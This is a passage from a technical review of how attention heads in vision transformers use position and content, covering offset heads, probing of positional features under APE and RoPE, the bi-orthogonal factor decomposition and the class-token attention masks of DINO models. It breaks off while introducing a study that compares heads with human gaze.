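A pruning experiment suggests that these models didn't need complete convolutions. In a variant whose heads could attend to elongated regions, some heads ended up attending to a very thin stripe of pixels or uniformly to the whole image. Cordonnier and colleagues removed 15 of these heads, out of 54 in the model. Five of the six layers then had fewer than nine heads and could no longer express a 3 by 3 kernel. Accuracy dropped a little, then returned to 93.4% after a few more epochs of training. The removed heads may still have been useful before pruning, because the remaining heads could have learned to compensate during the extra training.

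*ConViT* (2021) built the construction into a ViT. Its positional attention layers can start training as convolutions because the designers choose where each head's attention is centred. The model typically has ten such layers followed by two ordinary attention layers.

### Four forms of local attention

Walmer and colleagues looked at what heads learn in an ordinary ViT, which has no such help. Averaging the raw maps of patch tokens over all query patches would hide a head that attends at a fixed offset. If a head always attends one column to the left, the bright square is in a different place for each query patch, so the average is nearly uniform.

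They therefore shifted each attention map to centre its query patch before averaging over all query patches and 5,000 ImageNet images. For a ViT-B/16, that makes 196 × 5,000 = 980,000 maps per head. Each square in the averaged map represents an offset from the query patch, such as "one row up", and its brightness shows how much attention patches give on average to the patch at that offset.

The re-centred maps showed four forms of local attention:

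| Form | Where a patch attends |
|---|---|
| Strict | Almost entirely to itself |
| Soft | To a wider neighbourhood around itself |
| Axial | To a neighbourhood stretched along its row, its column or both |
| Offset | To a point or region on one side of itself |

These names describe where heads attend, but some of the patterns are weaker evidence than others that a head is positional. Any head that matches similar content could look strict, because a patch resembles itself most, or soft, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. An axial map might partly reflect horizons, walls and other straight edges in photographs.

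Offset maps are much harder to explain by content. Similarity is symmetric, so a head that simply matched similar patches would attend to the left and to the right equally often. Real heads can be asymmetric because their query and key matrices differ, and photographs have a typical layout, with sky above ground, so a head that linked ground to sky would attend upwards on average. But it would spread its attention over the upper part of the image rather than concentrate it on the patch directly above.

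Re-centring also misses heads that follow absolute rather than relative position. For example, a head that always attends to the top left corner depends only on position, but the corner lies at a different offset from every query patch. The re-centred average therefore spreads the attention out, and the head looks global.

Walmer and colleagues found offset heads under all six training methods, and then in all 20 models of an extended collection ranging from ViT-Small to ViT-Huge. Most offsets were horizontal or vertical, but some larger models also had diagonal ones. In the supervised and contrastive models, offset heads mostly occurred in the first three to six layers, while MAE and BEiT had them in deeper layers too. Walmer and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to draw attention to such heads. The fixed-offset heads that Cordonnier and colleagues had found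 in their CIFAR-10 models look like the same phenomenon, though those models were much smaller and used a different kind of positional encoding.

### Does a ViT need offset heads?

Walmer and colleagues call offset heads "absolutely necessary". A convolution can directly detect whether one feature lies to the left of another, because it has a separate weight matrix for each position in its kernel. A ViT has no such built-in mechanism. A soft local head can detect that a feature is nearby, but not on which side, because its attention is symmetric.

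A single head with a symmetric attention pattern cannot distinguish left from right. Suppose a patch has X on its left and Y on its right, and a head gives each of them half its attention. The head outputs the average of the two transformed vectors, which stays the same if X and Y are swapped. An offset head that reads only from the left would output the transformed vector for X in one case and for Y in the other. Adding more symmetric heads would not help, because any weighted sum of symmetric patterns is also symmetric.

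However, this shows only that some head has to treat left and right differently, not that it has to attend to one adjacent patch. Under the general version of the convolution theorem, several heads with broad, lopsided attention patterns can together produce the same result, and none of them would be classed as an offset head based on its attention map.

Under APE, a token can carry its own position, which offers another way around the problem. This doesn't help in the first block, where a token is just content plus position, because the sum of "X plus left" and "Y plus right" equals the sum of "Y plus left" and "X plus right". But once an MLP has processed each token separately, the token can contain a feature for a combination, such as an eye in the left half of the image. A symmetric head could then pass on the arrangement. This would be a clumsy solution, because the network would need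 such combinations for many parts of the grid, while one offset head works for every patch. Offset heads are therefore a convenient solution that emerges repeatedly in training, but they may not be necessary.

Whether offset heads are necessary depends on the task, and much of photo classification evidently doesn't require them. The ViT-B/16 that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained without position information could not have contained a head that picks out the left neighbour by its location, yet it came within three percentage points of the normal model's accuracy.

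Finding offset heads in every model doesn't settle the question either, because a model may reliably learn something it barely depends on. Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to remove all the offset heads from a trained ViT, remove the same number of other local heads from a copy, and compare how much performance drops on images where the arrangement of parts matters. Li and colleagues removed a single offset head, but that doesn't replace this experiment because a similar head in the next layer may have compensated.

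In the nearest later test, *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied four video transformers with 384 heads each, focusing on V-JEPA, which learns by predicting features of video. They removed a head by replacing its output with an average. They removed a random quarter of the heads 3,000 times, then ranked each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials that removed it. Removing the top-ranked quarter lowered V-JEPA's accuracy at recognising actions by 34.3 points.

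Removing sets of heads with short attention distances did more damage than removing equally large sets of top-ranked heads. These local heads also carried the effects of a small disturbance to distant parts of the video better than long-range heads did, because short steps over many layers add up to a long distance, as in a stack of convolutions. Yang and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by replacing the removed attention with fixed kernels, which route information the same way for every video. At least some of what local heads contribute therefore depends only on position.

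This is good evidence that local heads matter as a group, and that ablating them one at a time can underestimate their importance. The experiment did not separate offset heads from strict and soft heads, which also have short attention distances, so it does not test offset heads specifically. The models attend across time as well as space, so the result may not carry over to still images.

### APE models store position in their tokens

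Mannes and colleagues studied how models use position by changing the positional information that all heads receive, rather than by removing heads. They compared four ViT-B models with APE and four models with RoPE. The APE models were a supervised ViT-B, a DINO model, and two other supervised models, AugReg and SAM, which differ in how they were trained.

Their main measure, called "spatial structure" below, comes from the patch-shuffle test. It is the correlation between how similar two tokens are and how close they are on the grid. They also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict a patch's position from its token.

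In the APE models, spatial structure exists before any head acts, because the tokens already include the position vectors. In the supervised model, this structure reaches 93% of its peak by block 2 (the third block, counting from 0). Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on the tokens entering that block. For each of the 196 grid positions, they kept the feature most specific to its row and the one most specific to its column. Many positions shared a feature, so only 18 to 24 features remained in each model (20 in the supervised one).

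These 20 features work much like coordinates. Ten respond to rows and ten to columns. In each group, nine respond to a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands cover the grid in order. A feature for the second row responds there whether the picture shows cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano, and still does when the patches are shuffled.

Row and column features are also largely independent. On the supervised model, a probe for a patch's row normally explains 99% of the variation. Setting the row features to zero reduced this to 51% and left the column probe practically unaffected. Setting the column features to zero had the opposite effect. A probe identified a patch's exact position 22.9% of the time after both sets were removed, compared with 99.1% after the same number of random features were removed.

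Position information that disappears in this way does not return. The position probe's accuracy never rose by more than 1.5 points over the remaining blocks in any of the four models. This makes sense because APE supplies position only at the input, so later heads have no other source for it.

The classifier also depends on these features. Moving them between patches of the same image, so that each patch carries another patch's coordinates, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24.8 points in the supervised model, 24.2 in AugReg and 31.4 in SAM. (The DINO model has no classifier to test.) These drops are relative to a control that took the features from the same patch of another image, which changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points. In one example, the move changed the predicted class from coffee pot to water jug, although the image was unchanged. Mannes and colleagues selected the features only by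 where on the grid they respond, so the selection did not guarantee an effect on accuracy.

Some positional information lies outside the features. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a token imperfectly. When Mannes and colleagues set the features to zero but added back the part of the token that the autoencoder had missed, a probe could again identify exact positions 57 to 93% of the time. However, spatial structure stayed low and accuracy still fell by 16 to 22 points, so a probe can find position in parts of a token that seem to affect the model less.

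Positional information can fade quickly with depth. In the unmodified supervised model, a probe could read exact positions from 95.1% of tokens entering block 4, but from only 44.7% at block 6 and 8.1% at block 11. A head in the last blocks of this model would find it hard to pick out one particular neighbour, because most tokens there no longer encode their exact positions. This fits the finding that offset heads in supervised models mostly occur in the early layers. But fading can't fully explain that finding, because DINO models also have offset heads mostly in the early layers, even though positions could still be read from 68.8% of the DINO model's tokens at block 11. Positional information is necessary for a head to attend by position, but not sufficient. Mannes and colleagues did not trace which heads read the row and column features.

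### RoPE models compute it in their heads

In RoPE models, attention has to create the spatial structure, which starts at essentially zero and reaches 68 to 100% of its peak by block 4. The autoencoder found no comparable coordinate features, and passing tokens through it distorted spatial structure too much for reliable experiments. But the rotations are easy to edit. Leaving a pair of query and key dimensions unrotated removes that pair's row or column information exactly, without changing anything else in the head.

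Row and column information separate cleanly in naver ViT-B. A probe at block 4 normally identified a patch's row 65.5% of the time and its column 62.6% of the time. Without the row rotations, row accuracy fell to 7.8%, close to the 7.1% expected by chance, while column accuracy hardly changed, at 63.4%. Removing the column rotations had the opposite effect. The separation was less clean in DINOv3, where removing the row rotations also lowered column accuracy by 7 points.

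Probes can read a patch's row or column from its position relative to the edge of the image, even though RoPE scores depend only on how far apart two patches are. At block 4, probes identified the row or column of edge patches 95 to 100% of the time, compared with 14 to 56% for patches in the centre. A patch in the top row has no patch above it, so a head that normally attends upwards has to attend elsewhere and writes something different there. Offset heads in later blocks could plausibly pass this difference inwards, although Mannes and colleagues did not test this. They ruled out the class and register tokens as the main source by blocking attention from patches to those tokens, after which the probes still identified edge patches 72 to 91% of the time.

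A ninth model, which uses both schemes, shows that a probe can read position from the tokens even when the model cannot use it well. When the model's rotations were switched off, a probe at block 4 read exact positions slightly more often than before (88.6% of the time, up from 85.1%), because the embedding had already put them in the tokens. But ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The heads had learned to work with rotations, and position stored in the tokens could not replace them.

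### Heads that restore rows or columns

Because every block applies the rotations again, a RoPE model may be able to recover positional information it lost earlier. To test this, Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6 onwards. By block 11, all four models had recovered 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure. Much less returned when the rotations stayed off for longer. In naver ViT-B, recovery fell from 71% to 28% when the rotations were off in blocks 0 to 8.

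The models normally build spatial structure at different depths. At block 11, naver ViT-B had 71% of its normal structure when only the last six blocks had rotations, and 48% when only the first six did. DINOv3 builds the structure early and then preserves it, and had 50% with rotations in only the last six blocks and 85% with rotations in only the first six.

Mannes and colleagues then asked which heads do the rebuilding. They repeated the experiment many times, each time also keeping the rotations off in one head during blocks 6 to 11. They measured that head's contribution by how much the recovery weakened. They also removed only the row or only the column rotations to measure each direction separately.

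Most of the important heads restored position information in one direction, either rows or columns. Keeping head 6's rotations off in naver ViT-B lowered the row probe's score by 5.2 points and the column probe's by 0.1. For head 2 in DINOv3, the drops were 0.9 points for rows and 9.3 for columns. In Reg1-gap ViT-B, a model with one register token, head 7 restored rows and head 3 restored columns. However, one DINOv3 head affected both directions about equally, and the most important head in naver ViT-S, a smaller model trained like naver ViT-B, had no measurable effect on either.

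They also measured ImageNet accuracy in the three models that have a classifier. For each one, they had chosen the top rebuilding head in advance, by its effect on spatial structure:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Rotations off in blocks 0–5 | Further loss without the top rebuilding head | Loss from the same head with early rotations intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B | 84.6% | 70.5% | 4.3 points | 0.5 points |
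| naver ViT-S | 81.3% | 48.7% | 7.6 points | 1.2 points |
| reg1-gap ViT-B | 83.9% | 56.3% | 5.7 points | 0.4 points |

With the early rotations off, in all three models, removing the top head's rotations lowered accuracy more than removing any other head's. If the head had been chosen at random in each model, the probability of this result would have been 1 in 864. The margin over the next head was modest, at about one point in each model, and removing some other heads' rotations slightly improved accuracy. Giving the top head rotations for the wrong positions did nearly as much harm as giving it none in naver ViT-B and naver ViT-S, and slightly more in reg1-gap, so the damage comes from missing position information and not just from an unfamiliar input.

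As the last column of the table shows, removing the same head from an intact model lowers the score by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, and in all three models removing some other head lowers it more. The experiment therefore identifies the heads that matter most for recovering from a particular kind of damage, which are not necessarily the most important positional heads in normal use. The two roles do seem to coincide in the later blocks of naver ViT-B, where the heads that rebuild structure after damage are largely those that maintain it at block 11 in the intact model (a rank correlation of 0.88). In DINOv3 the same correlation is only 0.27.

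"Head 6" of naver ViT-B here refers to six separate heads, number 6 in each of blocks 6 to 11, each with its own matrices. The experiment always switched off the rotations of all six together, so the 4.3-point drop might come almost entirely from one of them, or from several that do quite different things. The row and column results have the same limitation, since a "row head" might be one row-specific head along with five that contribute nothing. Mannes and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing single heads in single blocks.

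The paper does not establish what these heads compute, since attention distance and entropy did not explain it. Walmer and colleagues re-centred heads' attention maps, but this paper doesn't, so it is still unclear whether any of these heads are offset heads.

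## Heads that attend by content

A content-based head attends according to what the patches show. With absolute position embeddings (APE), a token carries both its content and its position, so every query-key score mixes the two. Researchers can split the score into terms by averaging tokens over many images, then examine which terms matter, but the terms are harder to compare than they seem.

### Nine terms in one score

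Take all the tokens that enter one attention layer over several thousand images. Let $m$ be their average over all images and all grid positions, and let $p_i$ be the average of the tokens at position $i$ alone, minus $m$. Whatever remains of a token in a particular image is its content part $c_i$:

$$x_i = m + p_i + c_i$$

Suppose one of a token's 768 numbers is 4.0 in a certain photograph. If that number averages 2.0 over all images and positions, and 2.5 over all images at this token's position, then the 4.0 is the sum of a global mean of 2.0, a positional part of 0.5 and a content part of 1.5.

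The names "positional part" and "content part" are slightly imprecise. Photographs often have sky at the top and an object in the middle, so the positional part includes the typical content of each place as well as the model's own positional signal. The content part is everything that varies from image to image.

Write $M$ for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Apart from a scaling factor, the query-key score is $x_i^\top M x_j$. Each of the three parts of the query token meets each of the three parts of the key token, which gives nine terms:

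| | Key: mean | Key: position | Key: content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: mean | $m^\top M m$ | $m^\top M p_j$ | $m^\top M c_j$ |
| Query: position | $p_i^\top M m$ | $p_i^\top M p_j$ | $p_i^\top M c_j$ |
| Query: content | $c_i^\top M m$ | $c_i^\top M p_j$ | $c_i^\top M c_j$ |

In the four-patch example, the fixed-partner head needs only the position-position term and the same-content head only the content-content term. The other two terms mix position and content: $p_i^\top M c_j$ lets patches on the left of an image attend to faces wherever they are, and $c_i^\top M p_j$ lets patches that show a face attend to the left of the image. The terms $m^\top M p_j$ and $m^\top M c_j$ contain nothing specific to the query patch, so they favour the same keys for every query.

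The three terms in the "Key: mean" column have no effect on attention. None of them contains $j$, so for a given query they add the same number $k$ to the score of every key, and the softmax removes it:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+k}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}+k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^k \sum_l e^{s_{il}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

Two keys with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Two keys with scores of 5 and 4 get exactly the same weights. (The class token can count as one more position, so the result covers it too.)

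This cancellation holds for APE but not for RoPE. RoPE inserts a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ that depends on the offset between the two patches, so even the mean-mean term changes from key to key. That term lets a RoPE head attend at a fixed offset whatever the patches show.

### Bi-orthogonal Factor Decomposition

In January 2026, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) used this split to measure which terms are largest in trained models. Their method, which they describe in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, takes the averaging step from earlier work on language models and combines it with a singular value decomposition of $M$. The decomposition writes $M$ as a sum of simple pieces called modes:

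$$M = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\,(x_i\cdot u_n)(v_n\cdot x_j)$$

Here $u_n$ and $v_n$ are unit vectors and $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the mode. A head has 64 modes because its queries and keys each have 64 dimensions. Mode $n$ raises the score when the query token's component along $u_n$ and the key token's component along $v_n$ are both large and have the same sign. If $u_n$ represents "ear" and $v_n$ represents "snout", the mode makes ear patches attend to snout patches.

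Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) had already applied this decomposition to ViT heads in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*. They pointed out that multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the keys leaves all the scores the same. The individual numbers in a query are therefore arbitrary, whereas the modes depend only on $M$, which makes them more informative than the queries and keys themselves.

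Doshi and colleagues then projected the mean, positional and content parts onto each mode. For a part $a$ on the query side and a part $b$ on the key side, the energy of mode $n$ is the sum of its squared contributions over all pairs of patches:

$$E_n(a,b) = \sum_{i,j}\big[\sigma_n\,(a_i\cdot u_n)(v_n\cdot b_j)\big]^2$$

They averaged the results over images and merged mirror-image pairs, such as position-content and content-position. This reduced the nine kinds of interaction to six.

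They applied the method to 5,000 ImageNet images in two models, a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2-B/14 with register tokens. In both, content-content interactions had the most energy, followed by content-position interactions. Together, these two dominated most clearly in the deeper layers. DINOv2 had more content-position energy than the supervised model in every layer. It also spread its energy over many modes, while the supervised model had most of its energy in a few.

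Some modes in DINOv2 are easy to describe. One content-content mode links eyes to heads, and another links ears to horns. One content-position mode makes patches in the centre of the image attend to hands. Position-position modes link the right side of the image to the left, or one set of stripes to another, regardless of what the image shows.

Doshi and colleagues report that heads in both models fall into three classes: content-content, content-position and position-position. The individual modes within a head specialise in the same way, slightly more cleanly in DINOv2. Doshi and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from multi-head attention itself and not from a particular training method, but two models are limited evidence for such a general claim.

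The models also differ in how well they preserve position. In DINOv2, the positional parts of the tokens keep the layout of the two-dimensional grid through all 12 layers, but in the supervised model they collapse almost to a line by layer 5. Doshi and colleagues believe that this stable layout, combined with content that changes from layer to layer, makes DINOv2 better at processing the overall shape of objects. It might also contribute to DINOv2's extra content-position energy, because a head can hardly combine content with position once the positional information has faded. But the two models have different patch sizes and only DINOv2 has registers, so the comparison can't show that self-supervised training causes these differences.

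### Large terms that change nothing

Doshi and colleagues measured energy before the softmax, so a large energy does not guarantee a large effect on attention. Mean-mean energy has no effect, and the merged mean-content energy averages two terms, one of which cancels in the softmax.

Even part of the content-content energy can cancel. In an underwater photograph, every patch may contain the same "blue water" component, which adds the same amount to every key's score. Suppose a query patch has three keys, with content-content terms of 10, 10 and 10 and position-position terms of 2, 0 and 0. Content has an energy of 300 and position an energy of 4, so content accounts for 99% of the total. But the attention weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, the same as they would be without the content terms, so where this head attends depends only on position.

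A simple correction is to subtract a term's average over all keys, for each query, before squaring it. That removes everything that has no effect on the softmax output, and the content energy in the example drops to zero. Modes can also cancel each other, which this correction would not fix. If one mode adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, the score doesn't change, but their energies add up to 50.

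It is also unclear how the paper compares the six kinds of interaction. Its appendix scales the energies separately for each kind, so that a head's 64 modes sum to one. This can show which modes carry most of a head's content-content energy, but not whether the head has more content-content than position-position energy, because both totals are one by definition. The comparison must use some other scaling, which the paper doesn't describe.

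The evidence for three classes of head is weaker than the evidence for specialised modes. According to the paper's main text, both heads and modes specialise, but according to the appendix, specialisation appears in individual modes rather than in whole heads. The paper's triangular plots, whose corners stand for mean, position and content, don't resolve this because a mixed interaction counts towards both of its parts. A head that does two separate jobs, with half its energy in content-content interactions and half in position-position interactions, would land on the same point as a head that only couples content with position.

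Doshi and colleagues checked that they had separated position from content by training a linear probe to predict each patch's position from its content part. The probe did no better than chance, but this result was almost guaranteed. The content part averages zero at every position by construction, so a linear classifier of this kind can do no better than ignore its input. A nonlinear probe might still predict position, for instance if patches in the centre vary more between images than patches at the edge.

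The most useful missing experiment is an ablation that deletes the content-content term from a head's scores, recomputes the softmax and all later layers, and measures how much accuracy drops. Doshi and colleagues don't report one. Scrambling positional features causes a large loss of accuracy, which suggests that terms with little energy may still matter a great deal. The paper's results therefore make it likely that most of the raw score comes from content, but they don't establish that content determines most of the attention.

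### Similar or dissimilar patches

A head that attends by content could make patches attend to similar patches or to quite different ones. A patch of fur might attend to more fur, which would help the model group the patches of one animal. It might also attend to an eye or to the grass behind the animal, which would put the fur in context. Both count as content-content interactions, so the energies don't show which one a head is doing.

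The directions of the modes can. If $u_n$ and $v_n$ are the same, the mode makes tokens attend to tokens that resemble them along that direction. If they are at right angles, a token that has only $u_n$ attends to tokens that have $v_n$, which may look nothing like it. Pan and colleagues therefore computed the cosine between $u_n$ and $v_n$ for every mode and averaged these cosines, giving stronger modes more weight:

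$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{\sum_n \sigma_n\, u_n\cdot v_n}{\sum_n \sigma_n} = \frac{\operatorname{tr} M}{\sum_n \sigma_n}$$

The second expression follows because the trace of $u_n v_n^\top$ is $u_n\cdot v_n$. For a random token whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the trace of $M$ is the token's average score with itself, and its average score with an unrelated random token is zero. The measure therefore captures how strongly a head's weights favour self-similar attention. It uses no images, so the layout of photographs can't distort it.

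The study covered 16 models from six families: the original ViT, DeiT (which learns partly from a teacher model), CLIP, DINO, and two methods based on masked prediction, SimMIM and I-JEPA. The average cosine was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. Attention thus tends to shift from similar tokens in early layers to dissimilar ones in later layers.

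The cosine rose again in the last few layers of DINO, DeiT, the very large ViTs and SimMIM, which learns to fill in missing pixels. Pan and colleagues suggest that the training objective affects the last layers most. Reconstructing hidden patches requires neighbouring tokens to be consistent, while classification benefits from gathering different kinds of evidence. They could test this with SimMIM by comparing the same model before and after further training on classification. The fine-tuned version lost the late rise and behaved like most other classifiers.

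Doshi and colleagues found the same decline with depth in their two models. In DINOv2 the modes ended up close to right angles, but some in the supervised ViT went further and pointed in opposite directions.

However, a high cosine can also come from a global mean that tokens share, which tends to make even tokens from different images resemble each other. If both of a mode's directions lie along that mean, their cosine is high, but much of what the mode adds to the scores cancels in the softmax. Pan and colleagues estimated this resemblance between tokens of different images and subtracted it as a baseline. The decline with depth remained, but the preference for similar tokens weakened.

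Position is another possible cause, because neighbouring patches have similar positional parts, and a mode with aligned directions might therefore match patches by location instead of content. Pan and colleagues note that some early modes do represent position. The right way to tell these cases apart is to project the positional and content parts onto each mode separately, as Doshi and colleagues do.

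Pan and colleagues also looked at attention maps directly, using Odd-One-Out, a dataset of 2,001 photographs. Each photograph shows a group of similar objects, the distractors, and one object that differs, the target. For one patch on the target and one on a distractor, the researchers measured how much attention went from each patch to the target, the distractors and the background. In most models, attention to objects of the same kind dominated in the early layers, and attention to the background and to the other kind of object grew with depth. SimMIM was again an exception until it was fine-tuned.

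This test is less convincing than the cosines because attention distance could explain the trend. A head that attends to its nearest neighbours by position alone will usually stay on the same object. A head that spreads its attention evenly over an image with 70% background will put 70% of its attention on the background. The published measure does not correct for how much of the image each region covers.

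A third test, on the ADE20K collection of labelled scenes, does take area into account. For each mode, Pan and colleagues took the five images with the strongest interaction and identified the labelled object that best matched $u_n$ and the one that best matched $v_n$, both relative to object size. $u_n$ and $v_n$ matched the same object more often in early layers than in late ones, although models varied considerably.

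In a DINO model, one mode in layer 8 makes the patches showing a fish attend to those showing the person holding it. Since information flows from the attended patches to the attending ones, Pan and colleagues suggest that the fish patches could acquire an attribute such as "being held". In a layer 7 mode, patches on the lower part of a car attend to those on its upper part and wheels. Both examples come from the images that activate each mode most strongly, so they don't show what the mode does on an ordinary photograph. Each example also describes only one mode, and a head with 64 modes can contain some that link similar patches and others that link dissimilar ones.

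### Grouping or selection

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* that a ViT's attention layers group patches with similar features. They distinguish this from attention in psychology, which selects part of a scene for further processing, often because that part stands out, like one red dot among green ones.

They read the dot product of a query and a key in the attention formula as a measure of similarity, so each token moves towards the tokens that resemble it, and similar tokens form groups. They compare this with relaxation labelling, an older technique in which a program repeatedly adjusts the label of each location to fit the labels around it, and they treat each transformer block as one round of adjustment.

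The argument doesn't work as it stands because heads don't compare tokens directly. A head compares $W_Q x_i$ with $W_K x_j$, and because the two matrices differ, dissimilar tokens can get a high score, as the fish and the person holding it do. Even a head that attends to similar patches may not group them, because the vector it writes could make them less alike. Pan and colleagues left the value matrix, which helps determine that vector, to future work.

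In the nine-term expansion, selection corresponds to the term $m^\top M c_j$. If this term dominates, every query patch attends to the same keys, and only the keys' content decides which. *Rethinking Query-Key Pairwise Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2022) proposed a design that drops the queries and computes each patch's weight from its own key, so all patches share one attention map. An ordinary head can approximate this design, helped by the constant bias that many ViTs add to their queries. The bias adds $b_Q\cdot W_K x_j$ to the score, and this term varies with the key but not with the query. Pan and colleagues leave them out because biases don't depend on the input, but this term does, so their analysis misses a possible source of selection.

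The three views make different predictions for a photograph from the Odd-One-Out collection:

| View | Largest term in the score | Directions $u_n$ and $v_n$ | Target attends to | Distractors attend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Content-content | Aligned | Itself | Each other |
| Context | Content-content | At right angles | Distractors or background | Target or background |
| Selection | Mean-content | $u_n$ along the global mean | Itself | Target |

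The cosines distinguish grouping from context, and they indicate more grouping in early layers and more context in later ones, at least in models trained to classify. In self-supervised models, grouping appears to continue into later layers. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) reports that, in such models, the patches with the highest affinity to a given patch are likely to lie on the same object. This agrees with the late rise that Pan and colleagues found in DINO.

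Selection is harder to rule out. The dominance of content-content energy seems to count against it, but Doshi and colleagues merged the mean-content term with its mirror image, which cancels. The Odd-One-Out photographs could test for selection directly, since only selection predicts that distractors and target both attend to the target. But Pan and colleagues put target-to-target and distractor-to-distractor attention into one category. If a head put all its attention on the target from everywhere, the "same object" and "different object" averages would both be 0.5, so detecting selection would require the four separate numbers.

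Mehrani and Tsotsos ran experiments on both halves of their claim. To test grouping, they made 1,800 images with four rows of simple shapes. Alternate rows belonged to two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue or size. They measured the output of the whole attention layer and compared its average value on the two groups, $a_1$ and $a_2$, in every channel:

$$\mathrm{GI} = \frac{|a_1-a_2|}{a_1+a_2}$$

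In a ViT-B/16, this grouping index stayed above 0.2 in every layer and exceeded 0.6 for hue in the first layer. Most of the other models tested also scored clearly above zero.

The index shows that the layer's output distinguishes the groups, but not that attention did any grouping. If every patch attended only to itself, no information would move between patches, yet a channel with a value of 0.8 on red shapes and 0.2 on blue ones would still have an index of 0.6. Comparing the index before and after the attention layer would have addressed this.

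To test selection, Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged each layer's output over all channels to get a map of what stands out, then checked whether the odd object was the brightest part of the map. On synthetic images with one odd shape in a 7 by 7 grid, the maps from most layers of the ViT-B/16 located the odd shape less often than chance. On the Odd-One-Out photographs, the target was less prominent than the distractors in every layer of every model except later layers of two BEiT models.

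They chose the output over the attention weights because the layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it affects later processing. The output at a patch reflects the information that patch has received, so it is a reasonable way to find which patches change, but selection is about which patches the others read from. Averaging over channels also lets positive and negative values cancel, so a patch could receive a large update and still look dark on the map. A more direct test would be to add up the attention each patch receives from all the others and check whether the odd object receives more than its share.

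Mehrani and Tsotsos also excluded the class token from their analysis, so their results cover only attention between patches. A model could still select the most prominent object when its class token gathers information for the label.

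## Heads that pick out objects, parts and background

In the last layer of a ViT trained with DINO, the class token often attends mostly to the main object in a photograph, although DINO uses no labels or outlines. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, described and measured this. Researchers have since found heads that follow faces, whole bodies or the background, but it is less clear whether these are separate types of head and what their attention maps show about how a model handles objects.

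### From attention map to mask

Caron and colleagues turned attention maps into masks. They kept the smallest set of patches that held 60% of the class token's attention and compared it with a hand-drawn outline. They used ViT-Small models, which have six heads per layer, and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with 20 kinds of everyday object. The score is the Jaccard similarity, another name for IoU, as a percentage:

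| Training | 16-pixel patches (ViT-S/16) | 8-pixel patches (ViT-S/8) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| With labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| Random baseline | 22.0 | 21.8 |

A mask unrelated to the image can easily score above 20. Suppose an object covers a quarter of the image and the mask covers a random 60% of the patches. The object and mask overlap on 15% of the image and together cover 70%, so the IoU is 0.15/0.70 ≈ 0.21, or about 21 out of 100. The supervised ViT-S/8 is therefore close to useless by this measure, and the DINO models are far better.

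The score measures how closely the region of highest attention matches the object's outline, not how much attention the object gets. A head that spread its attention evenly over the object and gave none to the background would score only 60, because 60% of the object's patches would already hold 60% of the attention. A head that gave the object 60% of its attention and scattered the other 40% thinly over the background would score 100.

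The example masks come from the best head of each model, and the heads differ a lot. In the last layer of the DINO ViT-S/8, different heads attended to different objects or parts, including some partly hidden bushes and a small flag. According to the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), the usual method averages the maps of all heads before turning them into a mask, which blurs these differences.

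A model with a poor attention map can still contain information about objects. Caron and colleagues also tracked objects through videos, without further training, by matching each patch token to the most similar tokens in earlier frames. On a score that combines the accuracy of an object's region and its contour, the supervised ViT-S/8 reached 66.0 and the DINO version 69.9, a much smaller gap than the one between their masks. The supervised model's patch tokens evidently contain a lot of information about which patches belong together, but its class token's attention doesn't follow those groupings.

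### Overlap layer by layer

Caron and colleagues took their attention maps from the last layer, where DINO and supervised training contrast strongly. When Walmer and colleagues applied the same 60% threshold to every layer of their six models, the overlap with object outlines levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all of them. Maps from MoCo, MAE and BEiT fitted objects about as well as DINO's. The overlap for the supervised model and CLIP was fairly similar to the others' in early and middle layers, then dropped sharply around the middle of the network.

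The drop coincides with a change in the maps. In the later layers of the supervised and CLIP models, attention falls on a few scattered positions, in a pattern that repeats across heads and layers and has no obvious relation to the image. Walmer and colleagues suspect that scene analysis is complete by these layers, which instead prepare the model's final output. CLIP's maps also depend on which token is attending. In its last layer, the average map of the patch tokens fitted objects much better than in the preceding layers.

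Walmer and colleagues conclude that all six models distinguish foreground from background well by the middle layers. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds because each value is the best score among 12 heads. Even if no head specialised in objects and the scores varied at random, the best of 12 would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The later decline is harder to explain this way, because every layer has the same number of heads.

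### Comparing heads with human gaze

In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) compared heads with human attention instead of object outlines. They trained 36 ViTs on ImageNet, half with labels and half with DINO. Each half had six networks with 4 layers, six with 8 and six with 12, all with six heads per layer. The comparison between training methods is unusually clean, because studies of this kind often rely on a single public model for each method.

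The main test used recordings of 104 people watching a 77-second video made up of 12 short clips from films and television, each showing at least one person. The viewers were 27 adults and 25 children with typical development, and the same numbers of adults and children with autism. The networks received the same video one frame at a time, so they had no information about motion.

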